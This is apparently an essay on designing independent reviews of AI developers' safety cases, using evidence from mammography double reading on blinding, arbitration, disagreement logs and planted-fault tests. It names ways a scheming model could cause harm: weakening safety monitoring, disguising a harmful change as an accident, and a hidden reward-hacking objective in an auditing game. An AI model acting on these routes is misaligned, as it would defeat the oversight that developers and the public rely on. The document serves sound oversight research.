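In the evidence stage, the reviewer first needs to know exactly what Google DeepMind is claiming. In the diagram at the top of the argument, Google DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text it mostly makes a narrower claim, about severe harm through scheming, and in the abstract it claims only that the model is "almost certainly" incapable of it. The reviewer asks which version to assess, and Google DeepMind confirms that it means the broad claim in the diagram.

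The reviewer then writes down three ways the model could cause severe harm inside the company:

- It proposes a faulty change to an important system, the change passes the normal checks, and the system fails worldwide.
- It weakens the company's safety monitoring, and a later model takes advantage of this.
- Staff come to rely on it so much that they stop checking its work properly.

The reviewer then sees the test results, which show that the model did badly on tasks that required stealth. The reviewer rates this as moderate confirmation that the model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans on those tasks, but only weak confirmation that it would lack such stealth in real use. Barrett and colleagues judged it the same way. The reviewer notes that the faulty change would require no stealth. They give the broad claim a provisional rating of "weak confirmation" and record that they are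 fairly confident.

In the argument stage, the reviewer learns that the developer's case depends on the premise that causing severe harm requires great stealth. The faulty change on the reviewer's list contradicts this. The developer supports the premise only with a short passage arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. The reviewer keeps the concern and adds real examples, such as the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers.

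The published case doesn't describe a gradual release system. If the argument had also described one that tries every change on 1% of machines and stops automatically if they fail, the reviewer could reasonably have downgraded the concern. The log would then read "new evidence: gradual release system", with a note to check that the system covers every important service.

In the opinions stage, the reviewer sees the developer's own list of weaknesses and its expectation that the safety case will hold in the near future. The reviewer compares that list with their own and takes another look at any weaknesses that only the developer noticed. The main product of the review is the weaknesses that only the reviewer noticed. Suppose the internal review had dismissed accidents like the faulty change as outside the scope of the case. The reviewer might be tempted to drop the concern, but they would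 have to log this as "accepted developer's view of scope". The commissioner could then point out that the developer had confirmed the broad claim three weeks earlier.

A reviewer who started with the argument could have found the same problem, as Barrett and colleagues did. But the argument focuses on whether the model is stealthy enough to cause severe harm, so a reviewer could spend weeks checking the stealth tests before asking whether the model needs to be stealthy to cause that harm.

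### What the evidence stage costs

Working out how a system could cause harm takes time, but Barrett and colleagues thought it was worthwhile because it gave them a deeper understanding of the system and made them less likely to think alike.

If the evidence stage takes ten of a reviewer's 80 days, they might examine only 13 claims in depth instead of 15. To make up for the other two, they would have to find about 15% more faults per claim. That would be easy if reading the developer's view first did as much harm as an AI that flagged nothing did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, and impossible if it did as little as a visible pass did in England. The evidence stage may also make up for the lost time by revealing an assumption that is not among the developer's claims.

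Blinded reviewers may also raise more false concerns, as the Dutch radiologists did. These should do less harm than in screening, because reviewers will drop many of their early concerns once they read the developer's explanation, before anyone else spends time on them.

Developers will probably mind the delay more than any other drawback. But raw evidence usually exists before the argument is finished, so the reviewer can begin while the developer is still writing. The developer would have to send any later test results as they came in, and the reviewer would have to update the record before reading the argument.

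A commissioner with a small budget could have just one member of the team follow the stages while the others read everything at once. That person would have to stay out of the team's discussions until they had filed their first record. Comparing their list of concerns with everyone else's would also give a rough idea of whether staged release was helping reviewers find anything new.

### Talking to the developer early

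Barrett and colleagues give a strong argument for early contact. They found the fundamental gaps in Google DeepMind's case almost immediately. With a close working relationship, they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing material instead of filling the gaps themselves.

Early conversations also expose the reviewer to the developer's opinions, but the reviewer mostly needs facts at this point. They might ask which staff can use the model, whether a test included internet access, or whether training ever penalised suspicious reasoning. METR's question about training led Anthropic to discover that its own answer had been wrong. The developer can answer all of these questions without explaining why it thinks the model is safe.

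During the evidence stage, the reviewer could send written factual questions to a coordinator chosen by the commissioner. The coordinator would remove opinions from the answers before passing them on. If an essential part of the evidence package is missing, the reviewer should be able to return the package in the first week. Calls and meetings can start once the reviewer has filed the first record. They are likely to be more productive then, because the reviewer will have specific concerns to discuss.

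Some opinions will reach the reviewer. An engineer who answers a question about monitoring with "yes, and it catches everything" has given an opinion as well as a fact. This is a reason to keep the answers on file, so that the commissioner can later check what the reviewer had read before recording a view.

### Reviewers who work inside the company

Embedded reviewers cannot stay blinded. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, will hear what staff think of a new model long before anyone writes its safety case.

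Embedded reviewers can still write down their own views early. When training begins on a new model, a reviewer could record how the model might cause harm, then update the note before reading the first draft of the safety case. The note would show how the reviewer's opinion developed, but not how much of it came from informal conversations.

A better arrangement might be to divide the work. Embedded reviewers know where the company keeps its records and can tell whether a set of test results is complete, so they are well placed to assemble the evidence package. An outside reviewer who has not heard the staff's opinions could then carry out the evidence stage. The embedded reviewers would send the records without comment and discuss them only after the outside reviewer had filed a first rating.

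The contract would have to allow this explicitly. METR's embedded staff must keep their work separate from the rest of METR, so they could not simply pass files to a colleague at head office. The developer would have to approve the outside reviewer and provide a secure way to read sensitive material, and it may be reluctant to do this for one more person.

External reviewers also become harder to blind with each review. Someone who assessed a developer's last safety case already knows how the developer usually argues and which risks it considers small, and much of the next case may repeat the last one. That experience also makes the reviewer faster and better at spotting changes, and replacing the whole team every time would waste it. A commissioner could keep most of the team and assign the evidence stage to someone who has never read one of that developer's safety cases.

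## Settling disagreement between the two reviews

A reviewer who forms an independent view will sometimes still object after reading the developer's whole argument. Somebody then has to decide whether the objection should delay the model. Cancer screening researchers have measured how many missed cancers and false alarms result from the three usual rules for settling disagreements: recalling the patient if either reader wants to, consensus, and arbitration.

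### A million screenings under three rules

Hofvind, Geller and colleagues (2009), in *Screening-detected breast cancers*, analysed 1,033,870 Norwegian screenings. In 5.3% of them, one reader flagged the mammogram (scored it as anything but normal) and the other did not. Both readers flagged another 2.1%. Consensus meetings discussed all these cases and dismissed 40,312 of them, including two-thirds of the disagreements. The disagreements were well worth discussing, because they included 23.6% of the 5,611 cancers found at screening. But among the women whose cases the meetings dismissed, 117 later had interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screenings).

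Norway kept each reader's original score, so it is possible to work out roughly what other rules would have done with the same readings:

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Recall only if both readers flag | 21,928 (2.1%) | About 4,285 |
| Consensus meeting, as in Norway | 36,063 (3.5%) | 5,611 |
| Recall if either reader flags | 76,375 (7.4%) | At most 5,728, counting the 117 |

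Using the meetings to decide whom to recall found 1,326 more cancers than recalling only the women whom both readers flagged, and took about 11 extra recalls per additional cancer. Recalling everyone dismissed at the meetings would have taken at least 345 recalls for each of the 117 cancers among them.

That second figure makes the meetings look better than they were, because it leaves out cancers found at the next screen. A later Norwegian study by Martiniussen and colleagues counted those too. Of 30,242 women whom the meetings dismissed, 117 (by coincidence, the same number) had interval cancers and 277 had a cancer found at the next screen. Some cancers would be expected in any group this large. Judging by the rates among women whom both readers had passed, about 250 of the 394 cancers were in excess of the expected number, or one for about every 120 dismissals.

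In the same study, both readers had passed 81% of the women with interval cancers, so no rule for settling disagreements could have helped those women.

### Arbitration can cost more than it seems

The Dutch comparison of blinded and unblinded reading also included a simulation of arbitration by third readers. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, also tested a milder rule, under which the third reader ruled only on disputes about low-suspicion findings. The results of both simulations appear in Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*:

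| Reading and rule | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, either reader can recall | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| Blinded, arbitrate weak suspicions only | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |
| Blinded, arbitrate every dispute | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
| Unblinded, either reader can recall | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% |
| Unblinded, arbitrate weak suspicions only | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% |
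| Unblinded, arbitrate every dispute | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% |

After blinded reading, arbitrating every dispute would have avoided about 17 recalls for each cancer it missed. This trade-off is far worse than Norway's because Dutch readers flagged far fewer women, so the women they disagreed about were more likely to have cancer. The Dutch researchers also had better information, because every woman the readers disagreed about had gone to hospital for tests. In Norway, a cancer that a meeting dismissed was found only if it grew or somebody saw it two years later. A developer that dismisses an objection without investigating it will likewise rarely learn that the objection was right.

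Arbitrating only the weak suspicions reduced recalls half as much as arbitrating all suspicions, but it reduced sensitivity less than a third as much, and that loss was small enough that it could have been due to chance. This is a good argument for treating a reviewer's serious and minor objections differently.

The name of a rule can also be misleading. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), another Dutch study, describes a "consensus" discussion after which either radiologist could still insist on a recall. Over 106,093 screenings, this rule led to 1,448 recalls and a sensitivity of 68.6%. Recalling everyone either reader initially flagged would have led to 1,473 recalls and a sensitivity of 68.8%. The results were almost identical because either reader could insist. A contract that promises "consensus" between a developer and a reviewer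 should therefore specify what happens if the reviewer still objects after discussion.

### Copying keeps disputes from the arbiter

An arbiter sees only the cases that the readers disagree about. In the Dutch study, these cases made up 57% of recalls after blinded reading but only 29% after unblinded reading, so arbitration could affect a much smaller share of recalls when reading was unblinded.

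Unblinded reading without arbitration had the same sensitivity as blinded reading with arbitration (76.0%), but it recalled 2.8% of women instead of 2.2%. Second readers who saw the first opinion apparently settled some disagreements themselves, and did so less well than a third reader would have.

In Cooper and colleagues' English study, the recalls that second readers copied also usually bypassed arbitration. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* estimates that in Scotland, a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. If few cases reach the arbiter, both readers may be excellent, or one may be deferring to the other.

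The harm done when one reader copies the other's decision depends on the rule for settling disagreements. If either reader can order a recall, only copying a pass does harm, whereas if both must agree to a recall, only copying a recall does. If disagreements go to an arbiter, copying either decision does harm, because the readers appear to agree and the arbiter never sees the case.

A developer always passes its own safety case, so a reviewer who copies the developer's opinion will never cause a dispute, and even an excellent arbiter will have nothing to settle. The commissioner could decide what goes to arbitration by using the record the reviewer wrote before reading the developer's reasoning. If that record contains a serious concern that the reviewer later withdraws only because they trust the developer, the arbiter should still see it. Concerns withdrawn because of new evidence can usually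 stay closed.

### Who could be the arbiter?

A third radiologist has the skill to judge a mammogram and no stake in either earlier opinion. Someone with the same skill and independence is hard to find for a frontier AI system.

**The developer** usually decides today, because most outside reviewers can only advise. Its staff know the system and can decide quickly. But they are the first reader, so they would be ruling on criticism of their own work. Even if they are honest, they may not see what is wrong with an argument they have believed for months.

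**The board** can overrule the staff and delay a release. But few directors can judge whether a test of a model's stealth is valid, so they will probably ask the company's experts, who may have designed it. Directors are better placed to decide how much risk the company should take than whether a technical claim is true. They should at least read the objection in the reviewer's own words and question the reviewer without executives in the room.

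**A second outside panel** could have the necessary skill. Hackney and colleagues describe a Dutch programme in which two radiologists first discussed their 332 disagreements and settled 149. Three other radiologists then judged the remaining 183 without seeing one another's decisions, and a vote from any one of them was enough to recall a woman. They recalled 89 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Of the 94 they dismissed, three had cancer in the same place at the next screen.

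A panel on AI safety would have to come from a small field in which many people know both sides. The contract should name the panel members in advance, because a developer that picks them after the dispute begins can choose people who already agree with it. Members should also write down their decisions before they meet. Hackney and colleagues warn that one confident person can dominate a consensus meeting, and a Finnish team avoided discussion altogether for fear that one reader would overrule another. Hackney and colleagues found no study comparing a single arbiter with a group, so a commissioner with a small budget need not consider one good arbiter second best.

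**A regulator** can make a binding decision without worrying about being hired again. But it may lack the staff to make one before the release date, and it may not know about the dispute. For now, a regulator is probably more useful as a place to appeal than as the usual arbiter.

**Publishing both opinions** lets other experts judge the dispute and makes a good objection harder to ignore. But the developer can release the model while those experts are still reading, which in practice settles the dispute in the developer's favor. Some of the evidence may also be confidential. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold evidence should at least state that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

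The best arrangement is probably to split the decision between an outside arbiter and the board. The arbiter, named in advance, would rule on whether the objection was correct, and the board would then decide whether to release the model. If the board went ahead despite an objection that the arbiter had upheld, it would have to give its reasons in writing. The company would publish them with the ruling, so that the directors couldn't claim the experts had found no risk.

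The arbiter will often side with the developer, and that alone would not indicate bias. Most disagreements in screening are false alarms. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that a British screening unit discussed 815 disputed cases over two years and found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disputes. In Norway the rate was about one in 40.

### What a negotiated draft leaves out

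Most disputes never reach an arbiter because the two sides talk first. In a Spanish programme that Hackney and colleagues include in their review, discussion settled 98% of 2,556 disagreements. That percentage doesn't show whether the radiologists persuaded each other or one gave way to get through the list of cases.

Developers and outside reviewers do much of their talking through drafts. About half of METR's original objections had disappeared by the final version of its pilot review. An objection can disappear for several reasons:

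- The developer fixed the problem.
- The developer explained something that the reviewer had misunderstood.
- The developer reworded the claim so that the objection no longer applied to it.
- The reviewer ran out of time, or got tired of arguing.

Someone who reads only the final version can't tell these apart, or even know there was an objection. Publishing the original review too, as METR later did, shows which objections disappeared, but readers may still have to guess why.

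The Norwegian data show why it is useful to keep each reader's first opinion. If the readers had recorded only what they agreed at the meeting, the 40,312 dismissed cases would have looked like any other normal mammograms, and nobody could have discovered that these women had more than twice the usual odds of an interval cancer. In a later Oslo trial, the database locked each reader's score as soon as they finished reading.

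### Keeping a disagreement log

A commissioner can get the same benefit from a log with one entry for each serious objection. Each entry should contain the reviewer's first reading, the developer's answer and the resolution, and nobody should be able to edit the first reading afterwards. The resolution should be one of six set categories: fixed, explained, claim narrowed, risk accepted, withdrawn or overruled. Whoever made the decision should sign it and give a reason.

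The log below again concerns Google DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The first reading is based on Barrett and colleagues' criticism, and everything after it is invented.

| Entry | What the log records |
|---|---|
| First reading (locked) | Serious objection. The case supports this claim only with an analogy to human staff. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures caused huge losses without any stealth. Proof that the company's checks would stop a harmful change would answer the objection. |
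| Developer's answer | Both failures were accidents, and this case is about deliberate scheming. The company also tries each change on 1% of machines first. |
| Reviewer's response | A scheming model could disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake. The gradual release is new evidence, but nobody has shown that it covers every important system. |
| Arbiter's ruling | Objection upheld. Checks that miss an accident could also miss an attack that looks like one. |
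| Resolution | Claim narrowed. Only research teams that cannot change live systems may use the model. |
| Remaining doubt | Other teams might copy the model's code into live systems. The head of safety accepts this risk until somebody proposes wider access. |

The last row follows another of Barrett and colleagues' recommendations, that any doubt remaining in a safety-critical case should come with a risk assessment that has been communicated and accepted. Google DeepMind had listed several doubts about its own case but had not explained why it could accept them.

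A negotiated final draft might include only the claim that research teams without access to live systems will use the model, and that severe harm is therefore unlikely. This would be true, and a reader would have no reason to question it. Six months later, a manager might want to let the model change live systems. They would find in the log, but not in the draft, that the original argument had failed on exactly this point.

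Some entries will contain secrets, but the developer could still publish the number of serious objections in each category. Ten objections marked "fixed" would suggest that the review was useful, while ten marked "withdrawn" would call for an explanation.

### When one objection should be enough

Programmes with arbitration accept some missed cancers to avoid many false recalls, even though a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall. In one Italian study that Hackney and colleagues summarise, arbitration would have avoided 151 recalls and saved €21,248 for each cancer it missed. The estimate is shaky because the researchers had followed up fewer than half of the dismissed cases and found only two cancers among them.

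A missed fault in an AI model may do far more harm than a delay, which is a reason to let either reviewer stop a release. Whether either should always have that power depends on how often the dismissed objections are right.

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, an outside reviewer makes 20 serious objections over several years, each about a different release, and the developer disputes them all. Four objections are correct. Under a consensus rule, an objection stops a release only if both sides accept it after discussion. The two sides accept three of the four correct objections and two of the 16 mistaken ones. Each delay costs $50 million.

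| | Either reviewer can stop a release | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of the delays | $1 billion | $250 million |
| Faulty models released | 0 | 1 |
| Total, if a faulty release costs $200 million on average | $1 billion | $450 million |
| Total, if a faulty release costs $2 billion on average | $1 billion | $2.25 billion |

Consensus avoids 15 delays but releases one faulty model, so the two rules cost the same when a faulty release costs 15 times as much as a delay, or $750 million. In general, letting either reviewer stop a release is cheaper when:

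chance that a dismissed objection is right × cost of a faulty release > cost of a delay

The same formula works for screening. Based on the count of 117 interval cancers, Norway should have kept its meetings unless missing a cancer was more than about 345 times as bad as a needless recall. For the Dutch programme with blinded reading, the figure was about 17, so recalling every woman whose readers disagreed was much easier to justify there.

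The cost of a faulty release has to be an average, because many faults in a safety case would never cause harm. If one faulty release in 100 caused a disaster, the disaster would have to cost more than $75 billion for the either-reviewer rule to be cheaper. Barrett and colleagues counted losses above $1 billion as severe harm. If the disaster cost $1 billion at those odds, consensus would be much cheaper. Where a fault could contribute to thousands of deaths or the loss of control over a model, the either-reviewer rule looks much better.

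It also looks better if the developer dominates the discussion. Suppose consensus accepted only one of the four correct objections and none of the mistaken ones. Consensus would then dismiss 19 objections, three of them correct, and the break-even cost would fall from $750 million to about $320 million.

A sensible contract would therefore let the outside reviewer stop a release over objections that could change the conclusion about a catastrophic risk, and leave other objections to discussion or arbitration. Norway had a similar rule. According to Hackney and colleagues, the meetings could dismiss a score of 2 ("probably benign"), but could dismiss a score of 3 or higher only if the reader who gave it agreed.

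The developer should not choose the rule alone, because it pays for the delay while other people suffer most of the harm from a faulty release. If it expected to bear a tenth of the cost of a faulty release, it would prefer consensus as long as the total cost was below $7.5 billion.

### Would a veto make reviewers timid?

The calculation assumes that reviewers object just as often when an objection can stop a release, but they may object less. An adviser can mention a doubt with little consequence, while a reviewer with a veto knows that the same doubt could cost the developer $50 million and may keep quiet unless certain. The developer may also replace a reviewer who uses the veto, which could discourage the next one from using it.

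In the example, consensus dismisses one of the four correct objections. If having a veto made the reviewer withhold two of the four, more faulty models would be released than under consensus. A veto prevents more faulty releases than consensus only if it leads the reviewer to withhold fewer correct objections than discussion would dismiss.

Nobody has measured how willing AI reviewers are to insist on their objections. The radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' study could insist on a recall after discussion, and they dropped only 25 recalls in 106,093 screenings. They therefore seem to have been willing to insist, although some may have deferred earlier because they could see the first reader's opinion. But the colleague they disagreed with had not hired them and did not lose money when they recalled a woman.

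A commissioner can make a veto easier to use. The contract could state that any critical objection automatically delays the release, so the reviewer would only have to grade each objection. The delay could end after two weeks unless the arbiter upheld the objection, so a mistaken objection would do much less harm. The contract could also guarantee the reviewer's fee and position for several safety cases, and require the developer to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

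A timid reviewer might still downgrade a critical objection to avoid causing a delay. The locked first readings would help the commissioner notice this. If objections regularly started as critical and became minor just before the release date, with no new evidence in the log, the commissioner should privately ask the reviewer what changed their mind.

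## Testing whether the review finds faults

A log of objections records what a reviewer found and what became of it, but not what the reviewer missed. Screening programmes have several ways to count what their readers miss, but reviewers of safety cases have almost none.

### How screening programmes measure their readers

The main method is to wait for faults to appear after the review. When a woman in England develops breast cancer between screens, her screening service reviews her last mammogram. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* requires at least two reviewers to examine the old images separately, before they see the newer ones showing where the tumour was. They then decide whether the old mammogram looked normal, showed something visible only with hindsight, or was so obviously malignant that they would all have recalled the woman.

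According to the guidance, screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women screened, and about 3 have an interval cancer. Only about 7% of the interval cancers belong in the worst group, partly because, under the rules, one reviewer's doubt is enough to move a case out of that group.

Measuring one reader's sensitivity takes much longer. At these rates, an English reader who does the minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 60 women with cancer. If the reader flags 45 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 85%. The last interval cancers also take three years to appear. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training screening readers, warns that an audit can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader against national standards.

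Test sets with known answers are quicker. All UK screening readers must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which offers a set of 60 mammograms twice a year. The sets typically contain an unusually large number of difficult cancers, according to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023). The scheme can detect differences between groups of readers. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, Chen (2016) found that 59 new readers correctly recalled 73% of the women with cancer in one set, while 726 experienced readers recalled 86%.

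The PERFORMS test is less good at ranking individual readers. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, sorted 447 readers into four groups by their cancer detection and recall rates at work. Readers who found many cancers at work had higher test scores than those who recalled many women but found few cancers. But the published statistics imply that the grouping explained only about 4% of the variation in scores. Chance differences in the real-life rates may partly explain why the link was so weak. NHS services use real-life data as well as the test. Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers compare the two every year and discuss their recall and cancer detection rates at their annual appraisal.

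A safety case reviewer has no test set, no minimum number of cases and hardly any outcomes to check. METR has reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about risk, and nobody knows how many serious faults those arguments contained.

### Why a second check lapses

People are worse at finding things they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target on a screen. Participants missed 7% of targets when one appeared half the time, 16% when one appeared a tenth of the time, and 30% when one appeared 1% of the time.

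Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed during ordinary work.

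Besides how common cancer was, the two settings differed in that no patient's care depended on the study session, which should have made the radiologists less careful there, if anything. They also raised more false alarms in the study (27% against 20%), though this difference could be due to chance. When they expected to find cancer, they may have both searched harder and been more willing to call something suspicious.

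An outside reviewer who has passed several safety cases in a row may likewise expect the next one to be sound. Telling the reviewer to concentrate would probably not help much, since the radiologists believed their patients were real and so already had a reason to concentrate.

Sharing a job can also make people less careful. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected feedback only on the team's performance made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than single monitors.

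Suppose an internal assessor would find 60% of faults alone and an outside reviewer would catch 30% of the rest. If each caught a quarter less than usual, together they would find only about 57%, less than the assessor would find alone. Reviewing a safety case is very different from a laboratory monitoring task, so the real effect could be much smaller. But it takes little effort to record who found each fault and tell both people beforehand that they will see their own results.

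In hospitals, a second check can become a formality. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) received a fully independent check. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

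The required checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did the checks, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of the doses that required a check had none or an incomplete one, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 36 independent checks were far too few to show whether independence helps. When checks were optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29% lower odds of an error. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have a reason to, but nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful generally.

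*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and not look at the first nurse's check until finishing their own. If a company reported that outsiders had reviewed all its safety cases, that would not show that the reviewers had worked this independently. The report could be true even if only one reviewer in a hundred had formed an independent view.

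### A sensible idea that found no extra cancers

Tiredness also seems likely to make readers miss things. Readers in England examine mammograms in batches, with a median of 35 women per batch. If attention fades during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be tired when they reach the same women. Reversing the order for one reader should mean that more women are seen by at least one reader who is still alert.

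Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, compared second readings done in the same order as the first with readings done in the opposite order, in a randomised trial with 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval excludes an improvement of more than about 5% in the number of cancers found. If one reader was catching what a tired colleague had missed, reversing the order should also have increased disagreements between readers, but it didn't.

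A later analysis of the trial's data suggests why. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found that readers' sensitivity did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a long break. False alarms became less common, and the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The trial had tried to fix a problem that these readers, who chose their own pace and breaks, did not have. Researchers had believed for more than 70 years that the problem existed, mostly because of laboratory experiments.

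Staged release and disagreement logs are also sensible, but they could disappoint in the same way. A trial with a million safety cases is impossible, so a commissioner who wants to know what works has to create cases with known faults.

### Planting faults in a safety case

Airport security services routinely test screeners by adding simulated weapons to X-ray images of luggage. For a safety case, the commissioner could hire an expert who works for neither the developer nor the reviewers to alter a copy of the case and its evidence, and keep a sealed list of the changes. The reviewers would agree to the test in advance, knowing only that some of the cases they receive may contain planted faults.

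The test should include several kinds of fault, because different people notice different things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards planted in a simulation. Physicians were more likely to notice a recorded allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants checked expiry dates more carefully. A test with only expired drugs would have underrated the physicians.

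Past reviews are a good source of realistic faults. Evans and colleagues included mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer a year or two before somebody found it. An expert planting faults in a safety case could copy the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no", or the sources that supported only a weaker version of Google DeepMind's claim. The expert would need to change the details so that a reviewer who had read about the original faults didn't recognise them.

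Suppose an expert plants 20 faults in copies of six old safety cases, leaving one case without any. The developer's internal assessor and an outside reviewer, neither of whom has seen these cases before, then review them separately. These results are invented:

| Planted fault (four of each) | Found by the assessor | Found by the outside reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary figure that does not match the raw results | 4 | 4 | 4 |
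| Source that supports only a weaker claim | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test run on an older version of the model | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unstated assumption about how staff will use the model | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad result that is in the logs but not in the case | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 10 |

The outside reviewer found 12 of the 20 faults, a sensitivity of 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the test can't show whether this reviewer is better or worse than the assessor. Both found nearly all the faults in the first three rows but few in the last two. This suggests that both are weak on the last two kinds of fault, but the evidence is limited because there were only four faults of each kind.

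An objection should count as a hit only if it identifies the faulty claim and explains what is wrong with it. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by calling every section "insufficiently supported".

False alarms are harder to count, because an old safety case may contain real faults that nobody has noticed. Suppose the outside reviewer raised 30 objections, 12 of them about planted faults. Another expert examines the other 18 without knowing who raised them, and judges ten correct and eight mistaken. The reviewer's positive predictive value is then 22 out of 30, or 73%. It would have been 40% if the commissioner had counted all 18 as false alarms, including the ten judged correct.

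The same test can measure the share of the developer's missed faults that an outside reviewer would catch. The outside reviewer found two of the seven planted faults that the assessor missed, or 29%, but the confidence interval runs from about 4% to 71%. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either side would take around 80 faults missed by the assessor, which would mean planting more than 200.

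That is too many for one commissioner, but several could share a test set, as British screening services do with PERFORMS. The set could contain short extracts, each with one claim and its evidence, so that a reviewer could get through many in a day. AI reviewers could take the same test. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports how an AI system read 600 PERFORMS mammograms that British readers had already been tested on.

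Reviewers taking a test know that faults are common in it, so their scores will probably be too high. A commissioner could also hide one or two faults in the evidence for each live review. The developer would have to allow the changes, and the commissioner would have to keep the altered files away from whoever decides on the release. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was planted if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. A commissioner could likewise tell the reviewer as soon as they raised a planted fault, so that nobody spent time investigating it. The commissioner would have to remove any planted faults the reviewer missed before the reviewer gave a final rating.

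Planting faults in live reviews might also make reviewers more alert. Evans and colleagues mention laboratory experiments in which people searched differently for rare targets after seeing a burst of pictures with many targets. A commissioner could try this by giving reviewers a short case with many faults just before the real one.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two separate reviews can also give an estimate of how many faults remain in a case. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

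For safety cases, each reviewer's list of confirmed faults is a catch. If the first reviewer finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂ and m are on both lists, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose that, besides the planted faults, the assessor found 12 real faults in the six cases and the outside reviewer found 10, including 8 that the assessor also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together they found 14, so only one should be left.

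This estimate is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the outside reviewer is just as likely to find a fault the assessor missed as one the assessor found. But both tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, so their lists overlap more, which lowers the estimate.

The planted faults show how large the error can be. For these, the formula gives 13 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 16. The two people found 15, so it implies that they missed about one, when they had actually missed five. In general, if the two find shares s₁ and s₂ of all faults, and Cov is the covariance between their misses, the formula gives on average roughly:

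estimated total ≈ true total × s₁s₂ ÷ (s₁s₂ + Cov)

Here s₁s₂ is 0.65 × 0.60, or 0.39. Both found the same half of the faults, so the covariance is 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11, and the estimate is only 0.39/0.50, or 78%, of the true total.

The same thing happens with real cancers. In the Oslo trial, the two readers of the ordinary mammograms found 146 and 152 cancers, with 123 on both lists. The capture-recapture estimate from these counts is that they missed about five, but tomosynthesis revealed another 55.

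The problem gets worse if the reviewer reads the assessor's list first, because the reviewer will then probably find more of the same faults, and the larger overlap will make it look as if fewer remain. So the estimate is worth calculating only if both people recorded the faults they found before seeing each other's lists. Even then, it is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

Planted faults give a rough correction to the estimate of one undiscovered fault. The two people together found 75% of the planted faults. If they also found 75% of the real ones, the 14 real faults they found imply a total of about 19, so about five are still undiscovered. This correction works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

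### Searching a model for a planted objective

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for safety case reviewers. The nearest evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit and other teams try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model whose hidden objective involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

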